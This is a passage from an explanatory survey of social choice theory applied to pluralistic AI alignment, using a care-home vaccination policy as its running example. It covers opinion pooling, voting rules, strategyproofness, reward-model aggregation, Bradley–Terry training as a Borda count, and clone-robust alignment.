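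These conditions resemble Arrow's, but their consequences are milder. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* shows that independence and a form of unanimity lead to dictatorship when the inputs are yes-or-no judgments, but to weighted averaging when they are probabilities. Under averaging, a dictatorship is the special case where one voter has all the weight.

### What averaging does to independence and evidence

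Averaging can create links between claims that every voter regards as unrelated. Suppose one voter gives a probability of 0.9 to the claim that the vaccine protects residents and 0.9 to the claim that most staff would accept a mandate. A second voter gives each claim 0.1. Each voter considers the claims independent, so the first gives a probability of 0.81 to both being true and the second gives 0.01. With equal weights, the averages are 0.5 for each claim and 0.41 for both being true, but if the claims were independent, the probability of both would be only 0.25. Under the averaged distribution, learning that the vaccine protects residents would therefore raise the probability that most staff would accept a mandate from 0.5 to 0.82.

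Dietrich and List note that many other pooling rules have this defect, and that it matters mainly when the voters' belief in independence reflects an understanding of what causes what. It is also a defect only if the system treats the average as its own beliefs. The average is right as a description of a population. If half the staff resemble one voter and half resemble the other, someone who believes one claim probably does believe the other.

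Averaging can also give a different result depending on whether it happens before or after updating on evidence. Suppose one voter gives the claim that the vaccine protects residents a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. A new study reports a result that is four times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If the voters update first, their probabilities rise to about 0.94 and 0.5, for an average of 0.72. If the system averages first, it starts from 0.5 and rises to 0.8. The answer depends on whether the developer gives the study to the models that write the comments or applies it to the averaged distribution. Dietrich and List warn that people who control when information arrives could exploit such differences.

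Geometric pooling, which they also describe, avoids the problem. It multiplies the voters' probabilities, each raised to the power of that voter's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. In this example it gives 0.8 in either order. However, it violates eventwise independence, and a voter can nearly veto an outcome by giving it a probability near zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts the lack of such a veto as a disadvantage of averaging, since an undesirable outcome keeps some probability as long as other voters favour it. But a veto would defeat the purpose of a distributional model, which is supposed to show how common each opinion is.

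For the same reason, such a model should let the voters update before it averages their views. Averaging first gives a higher figure because it in effect raises the weight of the voter who better predicted the study from 50 to 68 per cent. The weights should stay fixed because a study doesn't change how many people are in a community, even if it changes what they think.

### Sampling as a random dictatorship

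To give a user one answer, the system samples from d, which it can do by drawing voter i with probability w_i and then an answer from d_i. If each voter puts all its probability on its favourite answer, this is a random dictatorship, in which the favourite of a randomly drawn voter wins.

A random dictatorship that draws one voter and adopts that voter's entire ranking comes close to meeting Arrow's conditions. If all voters rank x above y, so does the group. The chance that the group ranks x above y depends only on how the voters rank those two. If every voter is equally likely to be drawn, all have the same influence. However, the
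method does not give a single group ranking for each profile, as Arrow requires, because different draws can produce different rankings.

The other attraction is that the rule is strategyproof, meaning that voters gain nothing by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only dictatorships are strategyproof among rules that always pick one winner and under which at least three different replies can win. The Borda count, for example, is not strategyproof. All three replies tie in the running example, so suppose the care home breaks ties in favour of the strictest policy. The mandate (M) then wins, although Fairness ranks it last. Fairness's true ranking is T, V, M. If it submits V, T, M instead, V beats M by four points to three, and Fairness gets its second choice.

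Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that every strategyproof lottery rule for strict rankings is a random mixture of unilateral rules, where only one voter can affect the outcome, and duple rules, where the outcome always comes from one fixed pair of alternatives. Drawing two replies at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules. No voter gains by lying in a vote between two options, but if every voter ranks M above T and T above V, and the draw pairs T with V, then T wins although everyone prefers M. If there are at least three alternatives and the rule must never choose one that everyone ranks below another, the only strategyproof rules are random dictatorships. Other lottery rules, such as maximal lotteries, lack at least one of these two properties.

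These theorems assume that voters are never indifferent between alternatives, but a value will often rank some alternatives equally. Two wordings of the same mandate may serve security equally well, as may two policies that prevent equally many infections. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no rule that extends random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both strategyproof and efficient, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness. Here, a rule is efficient if no lottery other than the one it chooses would be better for some voters and at least as good for the rest.

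However, random dictatorship has more strategyproof alternatives if voters' preferences share a common structure. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, and shows that a separate majority vote on every question is then strategyproof too. It also shows that random dictatorship can be very bad for total welfare, because the lottery ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose nine workers slightly prefer a vaccine mandate without exemptions, while the tenth is severely allergic to the vaccine. The lottery imposes the mandate nine times out of ten. The welfare loss in such cases has no upper limit, but it was moderate in four datasets of real choices, on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot replies.

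### Who could misreport

The people who build a model to represent a value may gain from a false ranking, even though the value itself cannot. *Modular Pluralism* warns that hateful fringe communities might seek better representation, or that someone might train a community model on hateful content.

Strategyproofness offers less protection here than the theorems suggest:

- A community model submits a whole distribution, and exaggeration pays. If 60 per cent of a community favours voluntary vaccination and 40 per cent favours a mandate, activists who want the first can build a model that favours it 100 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.3, this raises the final probability of V by 12 percentage points. A true random dictatorship is immune only because each voter is a person with one favourite.
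- The weights have to be fixed before voters report their preferences, and must not depend on the reports. A community that can inflate its membership figures gains influence without misreporting any opinion.
- If every voter has equal weight, adding a second version of one voter raises that outlook's share, for example from a third to a half if there were three voters. This can happen by accident when values overlap, as some of VISPA's do.

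The most effective manipulation is therefore likely to happen before the vote, in the choice of voters, training texts and weights. Neither of Gibbard's theorems covers these choices.

### How well the averages match surveys

Researchers usually measure success by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the model's distribution of answers matches the target and grows as the two diverge. In the general benchmark mentioned above, Zheng and colleagues report distances of 0.56 for Modular Pluralism, 0.38 for Ethos and 0.25 for VISPA. The choice of voters affected this distance more than it affected value coverage. On VITAL's health questions, the average distance over six composing models was 0.23 with VISPA's selected values, 0.25 with the ten Schwartz values and 0.27 with random ones.

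The figure of 0.56 needs caution. The benchmark's distributional questions come from moral dilemmas and worldwide opinion surveys. With the same composing model, *Modular Pluralism* reported distances of 0.22 on the dilemmas and 0.27 to 0.30 on the surveys. These are close to VISPA's result, so much of the apparent gap may come from differences in how the two teams ran the system. The dilemmas are also a weak test of representation, because the target for ambiguous ones is an even split that the benchmark's designers stipulated rather than a measured division of opinion.

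*Modular Pluralism* also found that the choice of models in the pool limits its accuracy. The community models improved the match with survey answers by 25.8 per cent for the United States but only 9.3 per cent for Nigeria. Adding one model trained on texts about African culture reduced the distance from survey answers for Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7 per cent.

*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces communities with demographic groups. For each survey question and country, a language model chooses relevant attributes, such as education or religion, to add to age and gender. The system forms groups from combinations of these attributes, generates several perspectives for each group, and obtains a distribution over the answers from each perspective. It then averages these distributions within and across groups. Tested on 28,763 question-country pairs and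 on a subset about health and the environment, the method reduced the distance by 8.4 to 26.4 per cent compared with Modular Pluralism, depending on the model and the test. With Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the distance fell from 0.355 to 0.268 on the full set.

Surprisingly, equal weights did slightly better than population weights, which gave 0.275 in the same test. Population weights would reproduce the national distribution exactly if every group's distribution were accurate and the weights were correct. Neither condition held, because Wu and colleagues calculated each group's weight by multiplying national percentages, as if education and religion were unrelated, and they found that the model's errors were larger for groups with more weight. Equal weights probably did better because they reduced the influence of these errors, so the result is not a reason to think that small groups deserve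 as much say as large ones.

### Learning the voters from disagreement

Population weights require someone to define the groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by learning the voters from data that record only what fraction of people preferred one reply to another. The method trains several reward models, which score replies, and gives each one a weight. The collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every two replies, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first equals the fraction of people who prefer it. Each reward model can then be used to train a separate language model. In the distributional mode, the system picks one of these language models at random according to the weights and returns its reply, so this mode is a random dictatorship of learned voters.

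Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. The number of reward models needed to keep the average squared error below ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues also prove that one can remove reward models with extreme preferences without losing much calibration.

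They tested the idea on four datasets of compared replies. A single reward model always prefers one reply or the other, so if people split 60–40, its error is at least 40 percentage points. Collections of only two to four models had a lower error than any single model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. The models in a collection also ranked new replies differently from each other, so they had not all learned the same preferences.

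Calibration on pairs does not guarantee that sampled answers match people's favourites. Suppose half the staff rank M, T, V and half rank V, T, M. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. The comparisons split the same way if half rank T, M, V and half rank V, M, T, but then nobody puts M, the mandate, first. A perfectly calibrated collection could therefore recommend the mandate half the time to this second workforce. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that no method can recover the shares of first choices from pairwise data alone. To learn those shares, developers would have to ask people to rank more replies or pick the best from a longer list.

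### From answer options to free text

The survey results above depend on fixed answer options, because the system compares the survey with the composing model's probability of beginning its answer with each option's label. Free text has no such labels. "The home should require vaccination" and "Vaccination ought to be compulsory here" give the same answer in different strings, each with a tiny probability, and a survey does not measure how often people would use either. To compare the model with a population, someone has to sort replies by meaning and add up the probabilities within each class.

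Averaging gives the same result whether the system does it before or after sorting answers into classes, because the probability of a class is the probability of an event and averaging satisfies eventwise independence. In their survey of social choice and alignment, Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings of one answer in a sample often reflects how the sample arose, not what people prefer. Extra wordings don't change an answer's average probability as long as each voter's total probability for that answer stays the same.

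Geometric pooling lacks this advantage. Suppose two voters each give a vaccine mandate and voluntary vaccination a probability of 0.5. They word the mandate differently, so each gives its own wording 0.49 and the other's 0.01. Pooling their probabilities for each meaning gives the mandate 0.5, but pooling their probabilities for each exact wording gives it only about 0.22, because a low probability from either voter sharply lowers the geometric mean.

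Sorting replies still involves judgment. A mandate with generous exemptions might count as a mandate, as voluntary vaccination or as a separate policy, and a model's distance from public opinion may depend on how it is classified. Many free-text replies also discuss several policies without choosing one, whereas a survey respondent usually has to pick an option.

Users also ask follow-up questions, and if the system draws a new value for each message, it might tell a manager to require vaccination and then draft a policy that makes it voluntary. With the averages in the table, two independent draws lead to different policy recommendations 66 per cent of the time. Survey benchmarks don't detect this inconsistency because they treat every question separately. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that drawing one person for all questions gives the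 same expected welfare as drawing a new person for each, but its measure adds up welfare question by question and doesn't count consistency between answers.

Drawing one value per conversation would keep the advice consistent and still give each value its share across many conversations. However, each user would see only one view, and might take it for the system's considered opinion unless the reply named the value behind it. A manager who wanted a particular answer could also start new conversations until it appeared. If the mandate behind that answer has a probability of 0.4, this takes 2.5 conversations on average.

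## Weighing scores from value-specific reward models

To find a reply that does reasonably well by several values, a developer can train a separate reward model for each value or person, score the same candidate replies with every model, and return the candidate with the highest total. A system that draws one value per conversation doesn't search for such a reply. The reward models can score any text, so the candidates can include compromises that appear in none of the value-conditioned responses.

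Suppose each value's reward model gives 10 points to the reply on flu vaccination that it ranks first, 6 to the second and 0 to the third.

| Voter | M | T | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Fairness | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Self-Direction | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Total with Security's scores doubled | 26 | 22 | 16 |
| Total with Fairness's scores doubled | 16 | 26 | 22 |

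The three replies tie. If the Security reward model used a scale from 0 to 20 instead, it would rank the replies in the same order, with gaps in the same proportions, but the mandate (M) would win. Doubling Fairness's scores makes weekly tests (T) win, and doubling Self-Direction's makes voluntary vaccination (V) win. Because the choice of scale determines which policy wins, the developer needs a reason to prefer one scale to another.

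### Why comparable scores escape Arrow's theorem

Adding scores satisfies a version of each of Arrow's conditions. It gives a result for every possible set of scores, and the totals cannot form a cycle because they are numbers. A reply that every voter scores higher has a higher total. No voter is a dictator, because large enough score differences among the other voters can outweigh any one voter's. The group's ordering of M and T depends only on the scores of M and T, which is independence restated for scores, a property the Borda count lacks.

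This escape relies on comparing one voter's gains with another's losses. Moving from T to M raises the Security score by 4 points and the Self-Direction score by 6, and lowers the Fairness score by 10. These changes cancel out only if a point means the same for all three.

In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds for scores that can't be compared between voters. Under this condition, the group's ranking must stay the same when someone multiplies one voter's scores by a positive number or adds a constant to them. Such changes can turn Security's 10 and 6 for M and T into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 1 and 0 or 1,000 and 2. Independence rules out using the scores of other replies to rank M and T. The rule can therefore use only which of the two replies each voter scores higher, so it is in effect combining rankings.

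### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding scores in 1955. His theorem concerns lotteries over the alternatives and has three assumptions:

- Each voter ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires, so that a lottery's value is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.
- The group ranks lotteries in the same way, with a utility function of its own.
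- If every voter is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the voters' utilities:

W(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

The third assumption makes the group's utility for a lottery depend only on the voters' expected utilities. The group's utility and the voters' utilities are all averages over the lottery's outcomes, so the dependence has to be linear. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever some voter does and no voter has the opposite preference, the weights can all be positive.

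Lotteries define what the scores mean within each voter. Security's scores of 10, 6 and 0 mean that it ranks T equal to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of M and a 40 per cent chance of V. But 20, 12 and 0 describe the same preferences, and giving the first set of scores a weight of 2 has the same effect as giving the second a weight of 1. The theorem therefore leaves the weights undetermined, so two companies could accept all its assumptions, use the same three values, and recommend opposite policies.

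The second assumption is also open to dispute. Suppose two nurses equally want the last dose of vaccine, and the group is indifferent about which nurse gets it. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the dose to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer.

Training a reward model does not supply the missing weights. The standard method, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers reply i to reply j with probability

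e^R(i) / (e^R(i) + e^R(j)),

where R is the score. A gap of 1 point corresponds to a preference 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 points to 88 per cent. Doubling the scale thus describes someone who chooses more consistently, as Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, points out. Consistency need not reflect how much is at stake. If one annotator applied the standard of security mechanically while another agonized over fairness, Security's scores would be larger and would count for more in the total.

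### Moral theories as voters

Moral theories are harder to put on one scale than people's interests, because people can at least tell each other how much a policy would hurt them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, examine this problem for a person unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as voters and weight each by the person's credence in it, meaning how likely the person thinks it is to be true. When the theories' scores are comparable, they recommend the option with the highest credence-weighted total.

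Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. Utilitarianism counts everyone's wellbeing equally, while prioritarianism gives more weight to people who are worse off. Suppose a drug gives someone nine more years of life, and the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length. At age 16, the gain is 9 units for the utilitarian and 1 for the prioritarian (√25 − √16). At age 64, it is 9 for the utilitarian but only about 0.54 for the prioritarian. If the two gains are treated as equal, one prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 17 in the second.

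One response is to rescale the theories' scores to give them equal influence. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating all theories' best options as equally good and their worst options as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object that this favours theories that rate nearly every option at one of two extremes. Their example is a person with 1 per cent credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99 per cent in a utilitarian theory whose worst case is 10 billion people living in agony. With equal ranges, one lie is as bad under the first theory as that catastrophe is under the second, so the person must not lie to a murderer at the door even to save their family.

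They prefer to equalize the variance, which measures how far a theory's scores spread around their average. A theory that gave every option the same score would never affect a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from such a theory. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. In the care-home case, either method would undo the doubling of Security's scale and restore the three-way tie.

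Some theories have no scores to rescale. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Kant's ethics ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help, without saying how much worse. For such theories they recommend the Borda rule, weighted by credence. In one of their cases, a judge can convict an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit (C). The judge has 35 per cent credence in a theory that ranks these A, B, C, 34 per cent in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 31 per cent in one that ranks them C, B, A. If the judge followed the most credible theory, he or she would convict. Under the Borda rule, with two points for first place and one for second, the retrial wins with 134 points, against 96 for acquittal and 70 for conviction, because no theory ranks it last.

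A rule that elects the option that beats every other in pairwise votes, whenever there is one, would also choose the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject all such rules because raising one's credence in a theory can make the result worse by that theory's own standard. The Borda rule never has this problem. It is not strategyproof, but that doesn't matter here because theories are not voters who could misreport their preferences.

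Weighting values by credence, the probability that each value is correct, suits one person deciding what to do. A pluralistic AI system meant to represent a population needs another source of weights, because the share of people who hold a value is not the probability that it is correct.

### Objections to the Borda rule

The Borda rule's result depends on how one counts the options. Suppose the candidates for the care-home question include two wordings of the mandate, tied in every value's ranking. Scoring each reply by the number of replies below it minus the number above it gives V a total of 1, each wording of M a total of 0, and T a total of −1. Adding the second wording breaks the tie in favour of voluntary vaccination.

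MacAskill and colleagues solve this by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size. An option's score then depends on the total size of the options below and above it. If the two wordings share the size of the original mandate, the tie returns. For free text, someone must again sort the replies by meaning and also decide how large each answer is. Using the probability that a language model writes each answer would settle the sizes, but it would also let that model's habits influence the vote.

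Removing a losing option can also change the winner. Another case from MacAskill and colleagues has the same pattern of rankings as the care-home table, with 40 per cent credence in the third theory and 30 per cent in each of the others. V wins with 110 points, against 100 for M and 90 for T. If M is removed, T beats V by 60 to 40. They accept this because calculating Borda scores over every conceivable option would be impossible in practice.

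*Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin) defends this sensitivity to other options, arguing that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it excludes information about how strongly voters prefer one alternative to another. Maskin's weaker condition lets the group's ordering of x and y also depend on how many alternatives each voter places between them. Only the Borda count satisfies this condition together with several other common ones. But the number of alternatives between two replies indicates strength of preference only if the list is reasonably balanced. A model that drafts five slightly different testing schedules can make the gap between M and V look larger for Security without changing Security's assessment of either policy.

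The Borda rule also discards information from theories that give numerical scores. If one theory scores three options 10, 9 and 0 and another scores them 0, 90 and 100, the middle option is nearly the best under both, but all three tie under the Borda rule when the theories have equal credence. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use the rule only for theories that rank options without scoring them.

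Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that both the Borda rule and equal variance can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory. This can happen when one normalizes each decision separately. Suppose the care home considers three unrelated policies, one at a time. Each policy is worth 1 point under two of the values and −3 under the third, a different one each time. In a choice between two options, both methods reduce to a majority vote when the voters have equal weight, so the home adopts all three policies. Every value ends up with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. With a fixed scale for all decisions, the home would reject each policy because its total is −1, but incomparable theories have no such scale.

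### A jury of personal reward models

Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, which Freedman published in May 2026, applies voting to the scores of people instead of theories. It avoids training a full reward model for everyone by assuming that people's preferences are different mixtures of a few shared components. If V is the list of component scores for a reply and wₙ is the list of person n's weights, that person's reward model is

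Rₙ = wₙV.

The system learns the components once, from many people's comparisons. Adding a new person then requires estimating only a handful of weights, and Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough.

A language model drafts several candidate replies to a question, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule combines the rankings to choose the reply the user receives. As opinions change, the developer surveys new people, estimates their weights over the same components, and retires older jurors. Freedman proves that the distance between the jury's values and the current population's is at most the sum of the average error in the jurors' weights, the sampling error from using a finite jury, and (ω − 1)δ/2, where ω is the number of survey rounds the jury spans and δ is the most that values can shift between rounds. Keeping jurors longer makes the jury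 larger but more out of date.

The experiments used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman fixed the components rather than learning them, using six concerns from a moral psychology questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. She also chose the typical weights by hand. The 16th-century population, for example, was 75 per cent traditionalists, who gave high weight to authority and purity, and 25 per cent reformists. Ranking pairs of replies with the estimated weights gave the same order as the true weights for 86 to 91 per cent of pairs.

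Juries of 30 then voted on ten replies to each of three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times and compared plurality, Borda, instant run-off and Copeland's method, which elects the reply that wins the most pairwise contests. When all jurors came from one century, the four rules had the same most frequent winner in seven of the nine combinations of century and question. When juries mixed the three centuries, the rules agreed only on witchcraft. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant run-off most often chose the 16th-century juries' favourite, while Borda and Copeland most often chose the 20th-century juries' favourite.

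Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are diverse, but her results support this only weakly. The 20th-century juries were almost as divided as the mixed ones, with an average correlation between jurors' rankings of 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the mixed juries. Yet all four rules gave the 20th-century juries the same result on every question. The experiments show that the procedure works on preferences that fit its assumptions, but they don't show that six components can describe real people.

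### What turning scores into rankings costs

The jury avoids comparing scores. As Freedman shows, multiplying a juror's weights by any positive number leaves that juror's ranking unchanged, so doubling Security's scale can no longer make the mandate win. However, the voting rule now takes rankings as input, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. The three values in the care-home case again form a majority cycle.

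Gordienko and colleagues give a real example with measurements that have no common unit. On a logic test, GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and then Qwen1.5. Ranking the models on each measure avoids deciding how many seconds a correct answer is worth, but it produces a cycle. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two.

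Jurors who share components can still have rankings that produce a cycle. If there were only one component, every juror would rank the replies in one order or its reverse, so no cycle could arise. But with two or more components and the negative weights that Freedman allows, jurors can usually rank three replies in any of the six possible orders.

Freedman prefers instant run-off because adding a near-duplicate does not change which answer wins. The rule still violates independence. In Mishra's example with three outputs, instant run-off elects A, but if the model had never drafted B, C would have beaten A by 70 per cent to 30. MacAskill and colleagues reject instant run-off because a voter can make an option lose by ranking it higher. To protect the Borda rule from near-duplicates, however, they need to assign sizes to the options. Freedman accepts the defect in instant run-off because it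 gives the same protection without sizes.

### Maximizing the lowest score

A developer who trusts the scores can keep them and still avoid simple addition. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe methods for training language models on a family of rules called weighted p-means. If sᵢ is voter i's score, which must be positive, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the group's score is

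(Σ wᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the weighted average. Lower values of p give more influence to low scores, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Choosing the reply whose lowest score is highest is called max-min.

Suppose the candidates also include a mandate with generous exemptions, which scores 5 on each value. Its total is 15 and each of the other replies totals 16, so it loses if the scores are added. It wins under max-min, because each of the others scores 0 on some value. Max-min therefore protects a minority from a reply it finds terrible. But it would also choose a reply that everybody scored 5 over one that 99 voters scored 10 and one voter scored 4.

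Max-min satisfies the same restated versions of Arrow's conditions as addition, but it depends on the levels of voters' scores, while addition depends only on differences. Adding a constant to one voter's scores raises every total equally, so the ranking by total stays the same, but the max-min result can change. If Security's scores for the original three replies rise from 10, 6 and 0 to 13, 9 and 3, V's lowest score becomes 3, while M's and T's remain 0. V then wins, although it is Security's last choice.

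This is a practical problem because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so a constant added to all of a voter's scores can be an accident of training. Setting each voter's lowest score to 0 would remove the constant, but adding one terrible reply to the candidates could then raise a voter's scores for all the other replies and change the winner.

Shapira and colleagues mainly aim to reduce computation. Rules other than the weighted average normally require retraining whenever the weights or p change, and their method replaces this retraining with a series of simpler problems that use weighted sums. They also build a small portfolio of models that does nearly as well as possible across a wide range of rules, so that people can compare the results before choosing a rule. To learn the weights, they use data on which objective people choose to give feedback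 about. These data show what people attend to, which may differ from what they would give up the most to protect.

### Several priorities within one person

So far each juror has had one coherent set of scores, but a single nurse may care about security, fairness and self-direction at once. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study what a system can learn about such priorities by asking a person which of two outputs they prefer. Their model adds up the weighted evidence for each output separately, giving s⁺ for the first and s⁻ for the second. A person is indifferent when both are small and conflicted when both are large and nearly equal.

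Suppose a nurse gives the three values equal weight and uses the scores in the table, divided by 10. Security favours M over V by 1, while Fairness and Self-Direction favour V by 0.6 and 0.4. The evidence is 1/3 on each side, so the nurse is conflicted. If the nurse instead compares two wordings of the same mandate, the evidence is zero on both sides. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, s⁺ − s⁻, so it predicts an even split in both cases.

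Flanigan and Si found evidence that such difficulty is common. In interviews from an earlier study about allocating kidneys, 18 of 20 participants hesitated, contradicted themselves or showed other signs of indecision in at least one of three comparisons.

They then simulated people who, when undecided but forced to choose, tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The errors in the learned weights reached 14 to 24 per cent of the maximum possible. The resulting decisions were usually still good, losing on average 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the available utility, but in the worst decisions the loss averaged 17 to 39 per cent of the largest available range.

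Letting people report indecision also made learning faster. With a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 when people always chose and their choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference added almost nothing. These figures assume that people report indecision honestly, but real participants might use the option to avoid effort.

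Some priorities cannot appear in pairwise comparisons, even when people answer honestly. Suppose a care home has two days of extra leave to share between two nurses, Ana and Ben, and the manager wants the worse-off nurse to do as well as possible. The manager cannot say who should get the first day without knowing who will get the second. If Ana gets the second day, Ben should get the first, and vice versa. The evidence for the two answers is equal, so the data do not reveal the manager's priority.

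If the manager weights this priority at 0.9 and favouring a relative at 0.1, the system learns only about the preference for the relative. It gives both days to that nurse, which yields a utility of 0.1, when splitting them would have yielded 0.95. Flanigan and Si prove that no amount of such data can reveal the missing weight. Their result concerns fairness across several decisions, so a developer can still apply max-min to the scores for a single reply.

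Freedman's simulated jurors have weights over known features and always choose between two replies, a special case in which neither difficulty arises. Flanigan and Si suggest asking real people to state their priorities in words, then using comparisons to estimate the weights. To learn how much the manager cares about equality, the system would also have to ask about whole policies, such as whether one nurse should get both days of leave.

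## Training one model on many people's comparisons

Most developers use RLHF with a single reward model trained on many people's pooled comparisons, rather than a separate reward model for each person or value. This process settles disagreements before the language model writes anything, so it has no value-conditioned responses and no composing model. The voters are the annotators who compare replies. The alternatives are the replies that the developer drafts for a given question, and an annotator may compare only one pair of them. The output is a score for every possible text, and therefore a ranking of all texts, which is the kind of result that Arrow's theorem is about.

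### Why Bradley–Terry training is a Borda count

Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If an annotator chooses reply i over reply j, the loss for that comparison is

−ln σ(R(i) − R(j)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

Here σ(R(i) − R(j)) is the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The higher that probability, the smaller the loss. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

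Suppose the data are unlimited and every reply can have any score, whatever scores the others have. Let P(i, j) be the share of people who prefer i to j. On average, a comparison between i and j then has a loss of

−P(i, j) ln σ(R(i) − R(j)) − P(j, i) ln σ(R(j) − R(i)).

As R(i) rises, this changes at the rate σ(R(i) − R(j)) − P(i, j), which is the predicted share minus the actual share. Suppose also that the developer draws both replies in each comparison independently from one pool of drafts. At the lowest total loss, the errors for each reply must cancel out over all its rivals j:

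average of σ(R(i) − R(j)) = average of P(i, j).

The right-hand side is how often i wins against a random reply, counting a comparison with itself as half a win, which is its Borda score on a different scale. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of R(i) for every reply, so a reply that wins more often must have a higher score. The trained scores therefore rank the replies exactly as the Borda rule does. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

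If the three rankings in the care-home example belong to three equal groups of annotators, each reply beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by two to one. Each reply therefore wins half its comparisons, so training gives the mandate (M), weekly tests (T) and voluntary vaccination (V) the same score. The standard method multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Equal scores leave the probabilities unchanged, so the model still recommends most often whichever policy it recommended most often before the feedback.

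Bradley–Terry training with free scores acts as a Borda count, so it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator, but it violates independence. It favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that a narrow majority loves. Suppose 51 per cent of annotators rank the policies M, T, V and 49 per cent rank them T, V, M. A majority prefers M to each of the others, yet T has an average Borda score of 1.49 and M only 1.02. Critics object that the Borda rule therefore rewards bland answers. Some developers replace each split between annotators with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the Borda rule into Copeland's method, which would rank M first.

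The result also depends on which drafts the annotators see. In the care-home example, if V appears in the pool twice as often as M or T, the tie breaks in favour of T even though no annotator's preferences have changed. T wins 54 per cent of its comparisons because it now faces V more often.

### Near-duplicate replies

Language models tend to write the same few answers in many different wordings, so a pool of drafts normally contains more versions of some answers than of others. The table shows the Borda scores in the care-home example after a developer adds a second version of the testing policy.

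| Reply | No copy | Everyone ranks the copy just below T | Nobody can tell the copy from T |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| T | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| V | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Copy of T | – | 3 | 4.5 |

If everyone prefers the original wording, T gains a point from each voter for beating its copy, and wins. If nobody can tell the two apart, each voter gives each half a point, and M wins because it beats both versions by two to one. Adding the copy thus changes the policy the model is trained to recommend, and which way it changes depends on how people feel about a difference in wording.

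In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a condition that excludes such changes. They represent each reply as a point in space, so that any two replies have a distance between them. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that, when a new reply is added within ε of an existing one, the two replies' scores differ by at most δ and no existing reply's score changes by more than δ. The condition applies when the data reflect the population's true preferences, since otherwise a new reply could add useful information. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet this condition, even with the usual penalty on large scores.

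Their remedy weights each reply by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other reply. For example, if the space is a square with sides of length 1 and three replies are at its corners, their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth reply 0.1 away from the third gives those two a combined weight of 0.42 and leaves the others with 0.34 and 0.24. Training then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both replies. Two versions of the testing policy would share roughly the influence that one had, much as MacAskill and colleagues divide an option's size between its versions. If annotators cannot tell the versions apart and the weights of M and V stay the same, this restores the three-way tie.

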